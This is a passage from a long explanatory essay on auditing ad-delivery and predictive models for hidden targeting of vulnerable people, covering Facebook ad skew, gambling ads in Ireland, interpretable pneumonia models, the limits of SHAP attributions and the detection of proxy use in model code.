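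These made up 12% of what participants saw on average, but the share varied widely between people. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the views of deceptive advertisements, compared with 60 for ordinary advertisements. The share of problematic advertisements was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

To separate the advertisers' choices from Facebook's, the team used the targeting details that Facebook provides with each advertisement. About a fifth of the advertisements had the default audience of all American adults. Among these, the gap between older and younger participants was still 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 13), and older participants also saw more clickbait. Black participants saw more clickbait overall but not among the advertisements with the default audience, which suggests that advertisers' targeting caused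 the difference.

Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining skew to Facebook's delivery system. That seems right if delivery includes the whole auction, but part of the skew could come from competition, as in the 2019 budget experiment, rather than from a prediction that older people will click. The researchers couldn't see advertisers' budgets. Their study covered only desktop browsing by a small panel and didn't measure whether anyone lost money to a scam.

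### Gambling advertisements in Ireland

Auditors can sometimes use public records instead of recruiting users or buying advertisements. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the advertisements they carry, along with who was targeted and who was reached. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* used Meta's public advertisement library to find 1,574 suspected illegal advertisements in Belgium.

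Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, used the same library to study Ireland. They found advertisements from 24 of 88 licensed betting operators and recorded up to 20 of the most recent from each, 411 in all. Of these, 91 were aimed only at men and none only at women, 304 were set to all genders, and 16 had no target.

The 411 advertisements had a combined reach of 12,690,245 accounts belonging to men and 5,458,438 belonging to women. These totals count an account once for each advertisement it saw, which is how both can exceed Ireland's population of about 5.15 million.

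The men-only advertisements account for 1,725,943 of the male total. Assuming they reached no women, removing them lowers the ratio from 2.3 men per woman to 2.0, and the operators' explicit choice of men explains about 24% of the gap between the male and female totals. The other 76% arose in advertisements without a gender restriction.

The study can't show how much of that 76% came from Meta's delivery system, because it recorded only targeting by age and gender. An operator might have set the gender to "all" and then chosen people interested in football, or uploaded a list of existing customers who were mostly men. Men may also be cheaper to reach in Ireland, as they were in the American budget experiment. Delivery may therefore have added anything from very little to most of the remaining skew. Petrovskaya and colleagues suggest that the delivery algorithms produce strong male exposure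 even without much explicit targeting. They also conclude that the advertising landscape is "actively aiming to recruit male gamblers", which is a stronger claim than the figures support, since most of the advertisements were open to everyone.

A University of Cambridge summary gives 2.3 as the ratio for young men, but that is the ratio for all ages. The gap was wider among younger people.

| Age | Men's accounts reached | Women's accounts reached | Men per woman |
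|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 1,394,683 | 443,736 | 3.1 |
| 25–34 | 4,520,017 | 1,661,662 | 2.7 |
| 35–44 | 3,160,860 | 1,487,032 | 2.1 |
| 45–54 | 2,019,578 | 1,009,827 | 2.0 |
| 55–64 | 1,023,088 | 525,816 | 1.9 |
| 65 and over | 572,019 | 330,365 | 1.7 |

Among Irish people aged 25 to 34, 1.3% of men have a gambling problem, compared with 0.2% of women. If Meta had reached equal numbers of men and women, chosen at random within each sex, about 0.75% of the accounts reached in that age group would have belonged to people with a gambling problem. With the actual mix of men and women, the share would be about 1.0%, so the male skew alone increases it by a third. If Meta's system had also learned to pick out the problem gamblers among the men, the share could be several times higher without any change in the library's figures.

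### Looking for a condition that Meta does not report

To detect that kind of selection, an auditor would need to know who has a gambling problem. The auditor could adapt the voter-record method by recruiting volunteers for two audiences. The first would combine people in treatment for gambling from one region with similar people without a gambling problem from another, and the second would reverse the regions. Meta's reports by region would then show which group each advertisement reached, as they did for race.

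Ali and colleagues tested whether two advertisements had really reached different audiences by calculating

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the group's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the group's share of both audiences combined. They required a Z of at least 2.576, which chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time. Suppose people with a gambling problem make up 55% of those who see a betting advertisement and 50% of those who see a neutral one. Z is 2.2 if each advertisement reaches 1,000 people, which is too low, and 3.2 if each reaches 2,000, so the auditor would need several thousand volunteers.

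Giving Meta the phone numbers of people in treatment would seriously endanger their privacy, and showing them betting advertisements could harm them. The nearly transparent pictures might prevent that harm, because the volunteers would see only a white square while Meta's software classified the hidden image as gambling. This would work only if the software still handles such images as it did in 2019.

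Even a clear result wouldn't identify the signal. Meta might have reached more people with a gambling problem because they were awake at night, had clicked on betting advertisements before, or watched a lot of football. Researchers can use test accounts to vary these behaviours one at a time, but they will find the signal only if they think to test it. To find a signal that nobody has guessed, they would need access to the model that produces the estimated action rate, or at least to its predictions and the data behind them.

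## Asthma and pneumonia: tracing a prediction to its inputs

Even people who have a model and all its data may not know why it scores one person above another. Medical researchers ran into this problem in the mid-1990s, when they trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model made of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without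 that treatment.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network could have classed them as safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, because anyone could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

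The pneumonia data and the ticket seller's data both record an outcome but leave out one of its causes. The missing cause was intensive care in the pneumonia data and would be a coming manic episode in the ticket seller's data.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the old datasets with a method that was both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and contained 46 inputs for each. A generalized additive model adds up one curve per input:

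log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. β₀ is the starting value for every patient, and each curve f adds or subtracts points according to one input. The curves can take any shape, because the training algorithm builds them from many small decision trees. The algorithm then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. It added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and an expert can view each one as a heat map.

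This additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model came close to them.

An expert can check a prediction by hand. The starting value is about −2.2, a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the temperature adds exactly 1 and the patient's other inputs add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. Suppose the patient also has asthma, and the asthma curve subtracts 0.4. The risk falls to 22%, and a hospital that admits everyone above 25% would send this patient home. The expert can set the asthma curve to zero, which restores the 30%, or redraw it so that asthma adds 0.4, which gives 39%. Every curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower the predictions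 overall.

The curves also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect changes in health insurance after retirement. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or be an accident of the data. An expert can easily see both jumps but needs other evidence to explain them.

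Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model could have shifted part of the pattern to related inputs such as wheezing. Editing the asthma curve after training leaves the other curves unchanged, although some of them may already contain part of the pattern.

The team's second model, which predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 inputs. That was too many for reading every curve to be practical, so they looked at which curves added most to a particular patient's risk. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had stayed in hospital 19 times in the previous year. An additive model also handles only single inputs and pairs, so it can't fully represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

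### Dividing a prediction into shares

For models without readable curves, developers can use attribution, which divides one person's prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

- φⱼ is the share of input j in this person's prediction.
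- n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that doesn't include j. The sum runs over every such set.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this person's values and the others vary.
- v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the change in that average when we also fix input j at this person's value.
- The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

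*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes this calculation as revealing a person's values one at a time. We start from the average output, reveal the values in some order, and record how much the average changes when we reveal j's value. The mean of that change over all orders is j's share. The shares add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output. With 40 inputs, calculating each share this way requires about 550 billion sets of inputs, so programs use approximations or shortcuts.

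The formula doesn't specify how the unrevealed inputs should vary, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a model has two inputs, late-night activity and spending, and each is either 0 or 1. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The model's output is the late-night value, so the average output is 0.5. For a person with a 1 for both inputs, the output is 1, so the two inputs' shares must add up to 0.5, the difference between that output and the average.

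| Values revealed | Average output if inputs vary independently | Average output if their correlation is respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late-night activity | 1 | 1 |
| Spending | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we let the inputs vary independently, revealing late-night activity always raises the average by 0.5 and revealing spending never changes it, so their shares are 0.5 and 0. If we keep the correlation, we can infer either value from the other, so the first one we reveal raises the average by 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.25.

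*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example to argue for independent variation, which shows how the output would change if someone changed an input inside the computer. Changing the spending figure wouldn't change the output, so its share should be 0. The other calculation shows what we can infer about the output from an input's value. If we learn that a person's spending is 1, we know that their score is 1, even though the model doesn't use spending.

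A developer who wants to know which columns a model uses needs to vary the inputs independently. Respecting the correlation between inputs is more useful for an auditor who wants to know whether high scores go to people with a diagnosis. If the auditor had diagnoses and added them as an extra column that the model ignores, the first method would always give that column 0, but the second could give it a share.

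*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies drawbacks to both choices. Respecting correlations requires another model of how the inputs depend on each other. Varying inputs independently tests the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a person in the example who is active at night but spends nothing. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a case in which an input's SHAP value is 0 for every real data point even though the output depends on it, because the model's behaviour on unreal combinations cancels out the effect. A company therefore can't prove that its model ignores a column by showing that the column's SHAP values are all zero.

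*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third calculation that accounts for how the inputs affect each other. If being awake at night causes people to spend, or a coming manic episode causes both, then raising spending doesn't change night-time activity, and spending gets 0. If people stay awake because they are shopping, raising spending also raises night-time activity, and each input gets 0.25. To use this method, the auditor must already know a good deal about why the inputs move together.

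An input can also receive a share even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one column counts all activity on a phone at night, including automatic updates, and another counts only the updates. The number of updates doesn't predict who will buy a ticket, but the model can subtract it from the total to estimate how long the owner was awake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists SHAP among the many methods that assign them importance. A marketer who saw the ranking might wrongly conclude that people whose phones update less often are keener to travel.

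### When a share is no better than a guess

A large positive share for an input doesn't reliably mean that raising the input would raise the score further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing.

For example, two models might score customers only on how many minutes they gamble at night. Both give 0.6 to a customer who gambles for 60 minutes, and both average 0.4 across all customers, so the share for night-time gambling is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in each. But if he gambled for 70 minutes, the first model would raise his score to 0.7 and the second would lower it to 0.5. The averages can still match because the models also differ on customers whose minutes are far from 60. The share is calculated only from his current score and the average, so it doesn't show whether gambling longer would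 raise or lower his score.

The theorem applies to any method with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the person's output and the average, and if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's share must depend only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method common for neural networks. The proof also needs three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the person's value.
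- The comparison data include values outside the range being tested.
- The model could belong to a family flexible enough to take almost any piecewise linear shape outside that range, as neural networks can.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the shares can guarantee that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%, the total for a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the models a company trains. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the shares showed which way the output would move if an input rose, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Methods that measure the slope of the output near the person's own inputs did much better on some of the tabular datasets,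 but not on images. The theorem covers SHAP only when it varies inputs independently, and the team left the version that accounts for correlations for later work.

They recommend changing the inputs directly and observing the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a developer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials will detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. Testing ten inputs that may act together takes about 20,000 trials. A company can easily run that many on its own model, but an outsider usually can't.

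In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when a single explanation adds to what we know about a model. They start with all the models that could have given this person this score, then keep only those that would also have produced this explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this test, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow ones. It also recovers the curves of an additive model. SHAP's shares are therefore most reliable for models simple enough for an expert to read directly.

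Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or show that an explanation holds for a region around the person. An auditor could also compare the shares for thousands of customers instead of just one customer. That gives more information but doesn't remove the problem of correlated inputs.

In the two-input example, the company could instead have trained a model that used only spending. That model would make the same predictions for every real person, but SHAP with independent variation would rank spending first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across them, and complete. It proposes averaging the shares over many trained models. If half the models used late-night activity and half used spending,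 each input would get 0.25. This average is more stable, but it describes what such models tend to use, and a customer or regulator may need to know what the company's own model used.

Retraining can change the shares a lot. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks were all accurate and differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet their attributions had an average correlation of 0.52.

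### A model of gambling harm

Attribution could be useful on betting companies' data. Ukhov, Bjurgert and colleagues (2020), in *Online Problem Gambling*, used Shapley values to study customers of LeoVegas, an online gambling company that employed two of the four researchers. They trained one model on casino players and another on sports bettors, using about 850,000 accounts in total. Each model was trained to predict whether a customer had stopped gambling there because of a ban related to problem gambling, imposed by either the customer or staff. About 6% had.

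The models used 40 inputs and the same kind of decision trees as the Korean study of mania. The AUC was 0.87 for casino players and 0.92 for sports bettors. At the cut-off the team chose, the casino model identified 27% of the excluded players, and 45% of its alarms were correct.

The team then calculated shares for 10,000 customers who were not in the training data. For sports bettors, the most important input was the number of bets per active day. For casino players, leaving country aside, the most important were the amount deposited and the length of sessions. Deposits began to raise a casino player's risk score at about €20 per active day. The proportion of bets placed late at night was one of the 40 inputs, but it didn't reach the top ten in either group. Night-time gambling could still be harmful, since other inputs may carry some of the same information.

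Some of the shares are misleading if taken at face value. Longer sessions lowered the predicted risk, starting at about 70 minutes a day for casino players and 100 for sports bettors. Ukhov and colleagues suggest that people who want to keep playing are less inclined to exclude themselves. This resembles the asthma rule, because a company that trusted the score might leave alone the people who gamble for hours. The model also predicted a higher risk for some people who rarely gambled, possibly because they were closing accounts they no longer needed.

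Registration in the United Kingdom stood out among the inputs because self-exclusion was much more common there. But LeoVegas presented the self-exclusion option differently in different markets, so the input may partly reflect the website's design. The ranking can't separate that effect from a difference in how common gambling problems are.

Other research has the same weakness. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that studies of gambling harm use stand-ins for addiction instead of clinical diagnoses. One system it describes combines SHAP with a language model that writes a justification for each risk classification. If the risk score counts long sessions as a sign of low risk, a well-written justification could make the error more convincing.

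### What an input stands for

If DraftKings applied attribution to its elasticity score, an investigator could compare the inputs that move the score most with those that predict self-exclusion. If rapid repeat deposits raised both the elasticity score and the predicted risk of self-exclusion, the investigator could start there, changing the deposit figures to see how the elasticity score responded.

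But no one could tell from the ranking alone what the deposits stand for. In the pneumonia data, even the column labelled "asthma" was misleading, because its effect on the prediction came from the intensive care that asthma patients received. Doctors could recognise this because they knew how hospitals treated such patients. If a later bedtime ranked high, a company would need similar outside knowledge to interpret it.

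Attribution helps even less when the inputs have no useful names. *Signal or noise?* points out that when a method highlights one wave in an electrocardiogram, the important property could be the wave's height, shape or timing. A ranking of columns can also miss a signal that a model builds from several columns, because each column's share may be small.

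## Searching a model's code for a hidden proxy

A model that combines several columns into one signal must compute that combination somewhere, so someone who has the code can examine the intermediate steps as well as the inputs and the output. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this, and a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies it to discrimination. One starting point for this work was the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant and marketing baby products to them.

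The method looks for a step whose result is strongly associated with the protected fact, such as pregnancy, and influences the model's output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls these properties proxy capacity and proxy use.

### Two thresholds

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program and look for ways to split it into a step, p₁, and the rest of the program, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. If X is the result of the step and Z is the protected fact, their association is

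d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left about the step's result, X, when we know the protected fact, Z. H(Z | X) is the uncertainty left about Z when we know X, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

The measure is based on prediction in both directions because, if one-way prediction were enough, almost any model with many inputs would count as using a proxy for almost everything. For example, a full purchase history may predict pregnancy very well, but pregnancy reveals little about the rest of the history.

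To measure influence, we take two people at random, x and x′. We keep everything about x except the result of the step, which we replace with the result for x′. The influence is the probability that this changes the output:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if it contains a step whose association with Z is at least ε and whose influence on the model's output is at least δ.

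Without the association threshold, the definition would cover harmless uses of data. For example, a shop might choose who sees an advertisement by combining purchases of scent-free lotion, which pregnant customers buy more often, and camping gear, which they buy less often, so that the two associations cancel out. The combination strongly influences who sees the advertisement but isn't associated with pregnancy. Without the influence threshold, the definition would also cover a decision tree that checks whether a customer bought prenatal vitamins, which is associated with pregnancy, but then makes the same advertising decision either way.

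Checking only a program's output is not enough to find a hidden proxy either. Suppose a shop uses a program to advertise baby products to pregnant customers who read its advertisements and to an equal share of non-pregnant customers, chosen from those who ignore them. Pregnant and non-pregnant customers then receive the advertisements at the same rate, although the program still contains a step that identifies pregnancy.

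### Finding the proxy in a small tree

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 users and wants to sell tickets to Las Vegas. Of these, 200 are unusually active late at night and 200 have doubled their spending since last week. Only 20 have done both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose those 20 are about to become manic and nobody else is. Another 300 users, spread evenly across all these groups, have been to Las Vegas before. The company's decision tree works like this:

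- If the user has been to Las Vegas before, show the advertisement.
- If not, check for late-night activity and then for doubled spending. Show the advertisement only if both are present.

The detection algorithm checks every expression in the program, including each question, each branch and the whole tree. If an expression occurs in several places, the algorithm tries each combination of places. It uses a dataset to calculate each step's association and influence, then returns every step that reaches both thresholds, along with its position in the code.

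| Part of the tree | Association with coming mania | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Been to Las Vegas before? | 0 | 0.41 |
| Active late at night? | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Spending doubled? | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Branch that checks for both | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Whole tree | 0.03 | 0.43 |

With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.02, the algorithm returns only the branch that checks for both night activity and doubled spending. It would not return either check alone, because nine out of ten night-active users are well, as are nine out of ten users whose spending has doubled.

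But the branch barely passes the influence threshold, a general problem with rare conditions. If a yes-or-no step is true for a share r of users, two random users get different results with probability 2r(1 − r), so the step's influence can't exceed that figure. The limit is 0.039 here, and would be 0.004 for a condition that applied to 2,000 people in a million. An auditor who set δ at 0.1, as Datta and colleagues did in one example, would miss the branch. One solution is to measure influence among the 20 pre-manic users alone, where replacing the branch's result would change the decision 69% of the time.

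The association measure also works poorly for rare groups. The whole tree scores just 0.03, even though it shows the advertisement to all 20 pre-manic users and only 30% of the others. An outcome audit that compared those two rates would reveal the problem but not the branch responsible.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that copes better with rarity. It divides a column's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and compares that share with

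T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all the records, and B is the strength of evidence the tester requires. If B is 19, a region must be 19 times as common in the group as among everyone else. In one of Sharma's synthetic tests, 92% of the people with a rare value belonged to the group. Mutual information, which Datta and colleagues normalise to get their association measure, was only 0.014 because so few people had the value.

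In the invented example, T is 28% if B is 19. Only 10% of night-active users are about to become manic, so the column passes. Sharma's test examines one column at a time, so it would find the combination only if someone had already made a column for it. The test measures what an input could reveal and doesn't check whether the model uses it.

### Removing the proxy

If the auditor judges a proxy unacceptable, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the proxy itself and the expressions inside and around it, and keeps the replacement that brings the proxy below a threshold with the least loss of accuracy.

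In the example, it could set the answer to the spending question to "yes" for everybody. The branch would then depend only on late-night activity, which has a low association with mania, but 126 more people would see the advertisement. Replacing the whole branch with "don't show" is more accurate because it changes the decision for only 14 people, all of them pre-manic. The other six pre-manic users still see the advertisement because they have been to Las Vegas before, so pre-manic users now see it at the same 30% rate as everyone else.

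The repaired tree agrees with the original for 98.6% of users, but the repair would cost the company much more than 1.4% of its sales. If 5% of pre-manic users buy a ticket after seeing the advertisement, compared with 0.1% of others, the repair removes more than half of the expected sales.

Datta and colleagues inserted a known proxy into a model to test how much removing it would change the model's predictions. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then placed the alcohol tree at random positions in the grades tree. The algorithm found the proxy every time. After repair, agreement with the unrepaired model fell roughly in proportion to the proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

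The repair doesn't always remove the step that worried the auditor. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues repaired an income model whose top question used relationship status, which often reveals a person's sex because two of its values are "husband" and "wife". The algorithm replaced a question about education lower in the tree and left the relationship question in place with less influence. The repaired model met the thresholds but still contained a weaker proxy.

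Sharma's alternative is to adjust a suspect column before training. A second model learns a correction from the other columns, so that no region of the adjusted column predicts the group too strongly. In a test on Californian census data, deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjustment kept between 51% and 89% of what education had contributed, depending on how strongly it reduced the link to the group. This suits a lender who wants to keep a useful column, but it would suit the ticket seller less if the column's commercial value came mostly from identifying people who were unwell.

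### What the search found in real data

Datta and colleagues applied the method to four datasets, acting as their own judges of which uses were acceptable.

| Prediction | Privacy concern | Step found | The team's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from US census data | Marital status | Age, sex and capital losses in combination | Removed |
| Contraceptive use, from a 1987 Indonesian survey | Religion | Low education | Possibly a concern |
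| Grades of Portuguese students | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable, since study affects grades |
| Interest in credit, from a US survey of families | Health | Number of children; income up to $33,315 | Children possibly inappropriate; income acceptable |

In the census case, the team left marital status out of the training data, but the model used relationship status, which was nearly the same thing. They removed that column too and retrained. The new model's predictions had a low association with marital status, so a check of the output would have found little. But the code contained a step that picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both about 0.1, which makes it a fairly weak proxy. Removing the sex, age and capital-loss columns to eliminate it might have damaged the model.

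The companion paper gives a real example in which parts of a rule were more strongly associated with race than the complete rule was. The rule was used to promote firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, and led to the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The association with race was 0.044 for the complete rule, and 0.051 and 0.060 for the branches that dealt with lieutenants and captains. The difference is small, and the dataset had only 118 people.

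All these findings come from decision trees. The team also analysed a random forest, which combines many trees, and a logistic regression, but only on the census data. The same relationship question appeared in all three of the forest's trees, and the algorithm could treat the copies as one proxy. Logistic regression was harder to search because any subset of its weighted inputs can count as a step, so each extra input doubles the number of subsets.

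Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a faster way to search linear models. They let a step include any fraction of each weighted input, measure association by the squared correlation with the protected fact, and measure influence by the step's variance divided by the variance of the model's output. Finding the most influential step above a given association then becomes an optimisation problem, and solving an approximate version took less than a second in their tests. If the approximate search finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds, but the search can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence.

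They applied this to a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The strongest association between any single input and the communities' racial make-up was 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Another proxy varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because other inputs cancelled most of its variation. Removing one suspicious input from such a model would achieve little.

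### Why the wording of the program matters

It would be better if the definition depended only on what a model does with its inputs and not on how someone wrote the code. Datta and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the definition must also satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- **Explicit use:** If the protected fact is an input and affects the output, the model uses it.
- **Preprocessing:** If a model uses the protected fact, it still does so after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value.
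- **Dummy:** Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** If the inputs are unrelated to the protected fact, the model doesn't use it.

The proof needs only three binary variables. Let X be a coin flip, and let Z, the protected fact, be 1 for a random half of the population. Y is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match, which we write as Y = X ⊕ Z. Any two of these variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

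A model that outputs Y ⊕ Z uses Z explicitly. We can add X as an input that the model ignores. Since Y always equals X ⊕ Z, we can then rewrite the output as X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z. By the preprocessing requirement, this model still uses Z. But the two Zs cancel, so the model outputs X and ignores Z. We can therefore drop Z as an input, and by the dummy requirement the model should still count as using Z. Yet X is unrelated to Z, so by the independence requirement the model doesn't use Z, and the requirements contradict each other.

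The team solves this by looking for proxies in the program as written. A program that calculates X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z uses Z, while one that returns X does not, even though both give the same output for everyone. Searching the code as written makes the task possible, but an auditor might find a proxy that has no effect on the program's output. A programmer could also hide a proxy by rewriting the code.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) illustrates a related difficulty with a version of a German credit dataset in which no single woman asked for a car loan. A model that approves single men who want cars and a model that approves all single people who want cars therefore make the same decision for everyone in the data, although only one uses the applicant's sex. Sonna and Grastien look for a minimal set of facts that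 guarantees a decision, and treat the set as a proxy if all the real people who fit it have the same sex. This avoids relying on the code, but a combination of facts may be missing from a dataset by accident. The method has had only a small demonstration so far.

Choosing which steps to check is much harder for a neural network. A network is a program too, but Datta and colleagues say that writing it in their language would make it prohibitively large. Checking the output of each unit separately could miss a proxy spread over hundreds of units, none of which reaches the thresholds alone. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, even before we allow different weights for each unit, so the search needs some way to choose which combinations to test.

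### Access, honesty and judgement

The auditor needs the full model, so outsiders who can only buy advertisements or open test accounts can't use this method. Datta and colleagues suggest an internal auditor or a trusted third party, partly to protect the company's intellectual property. They also assume that the company doesn't try to evade detection. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but a regulator investigating a hostile company would have to make sure it received the model the company actually uses, not a rewritten copy.

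The data must also be representative. If a step is linked to mania among real customers but not in the auditor's sample, the algorithm returns nothing, so nobody can judge the step.

When the algorithm finds a proxy, a person has to decide whether its use is wrong. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* warns that some machine-learning methods use any feature with even a small association with the outcome, so an auditor may find slight proxy use everywhere and need to start with the largest cases. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input whose use seems justified. When they exempted gang membership in an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, the remaining proxies for race were much weaker.

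In the ticket seller's case, each question looks innocent on its own, because a travel company has good reasons to notice that someone browses at night or has started spending more. The auditor has to judge the combination, which is objectionable only because of its link with mania. Datta and colleagues expect a company's legal, ethics and technical staff to make such decisions, but those staff would be judging a proxy that earns their employer money.

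### Who has the labels?

The algorithm needs a record of who became manic to calculate an association with mania, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. A later section covers methods that find signals without labels, but someone still has to work out whether a signal marks an illness.

Datta and colleagues suggest that an auditor could infer the protected fact from other data. They argue that this is ethically different from inferring it for marketing, and point out that search engines need to infer suicide risk to show people sources of help. But the inference can be circular. If the auditor labels users as pre-manic because they are awake at night and spending fast, the branch that checks for both will look like a perfect proxy, whether or not anyone is ill. Sharma explains how to lower the threshold to allow for errors in estimated labels, such as the estimates of race that American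 lenders make from names and addresses. That correction requires a well-tested estimate, which the ticket seller doesn't have for mania.

**Surveys** could supply some labels, since a company or an outside body can ask users about debts, gambling or mood. They would work poorly for mania, which people often fail to recognise in themselves. If only five of the 20 pre-manic users in the example reported their condition, the association of the branch would fall from 1 to 0.19, and the algorithm would miss it with ε at 0.5. At the rate estimated earlier, about 65 per million users entering an episode in a given week, a survey would also need about 1.5 million respondents to include 100 of them. Surveys would also reduce privacy by linking a new set of sensitive answers to people's accounts. An independent body could keep the answers from the company, although detailed activity records can identify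 people even without their names.

**Self-exclusion lists** are easier to obtain for gambling because betting companies already hold them. But the LeoVegas results suggest that the algorithm might find proxies for willingness to stop and miss the customers who most want to keep playing. People join these lists to be left alone, and some might hesitate to join if they learned that the company was also using the list to study their behaviour.

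**Clinical data from consenting patients** would give the most accurate labels. If people with bipolar disorder have an episode about once every three years, as in the Korean study, 300 volunteers with the disorder would have around 100 episodes in a year. Clinicians would record the episodes, and the volunteers would share their shopping or betting histories. The combined records would reveal so much about each person that a leak could be very damaging. To reduce the risk, a hospital could keep the records and run the company's model on them, so that the company never learned who the patients were.

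Like the participants in the clinical studies, most volunteers would already be diagnosed and in treatment. The auditor would also have to correct for the share of patients in the sample. If pre-manic people made up half of the sample instead of 2%, the association for late-night activity alone would rise from 0.06 to 0.47, and an ordinary question about when someone uses a website would look almost like a test for mania.

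## Race in X-ray images: a signal no one could name

In 2022, a team of radiologists and computer scientists reported that neural networks could work out a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and that the team could not find out how. Although race isn't a psychological state and the networks weren't used to sell anything, the case is relevant here because the search for the signal is well documented. The computer scientist in Tufekci's anecdote couldn't identify the signal for mania either, but this team published a long list of the explanations it had tested.

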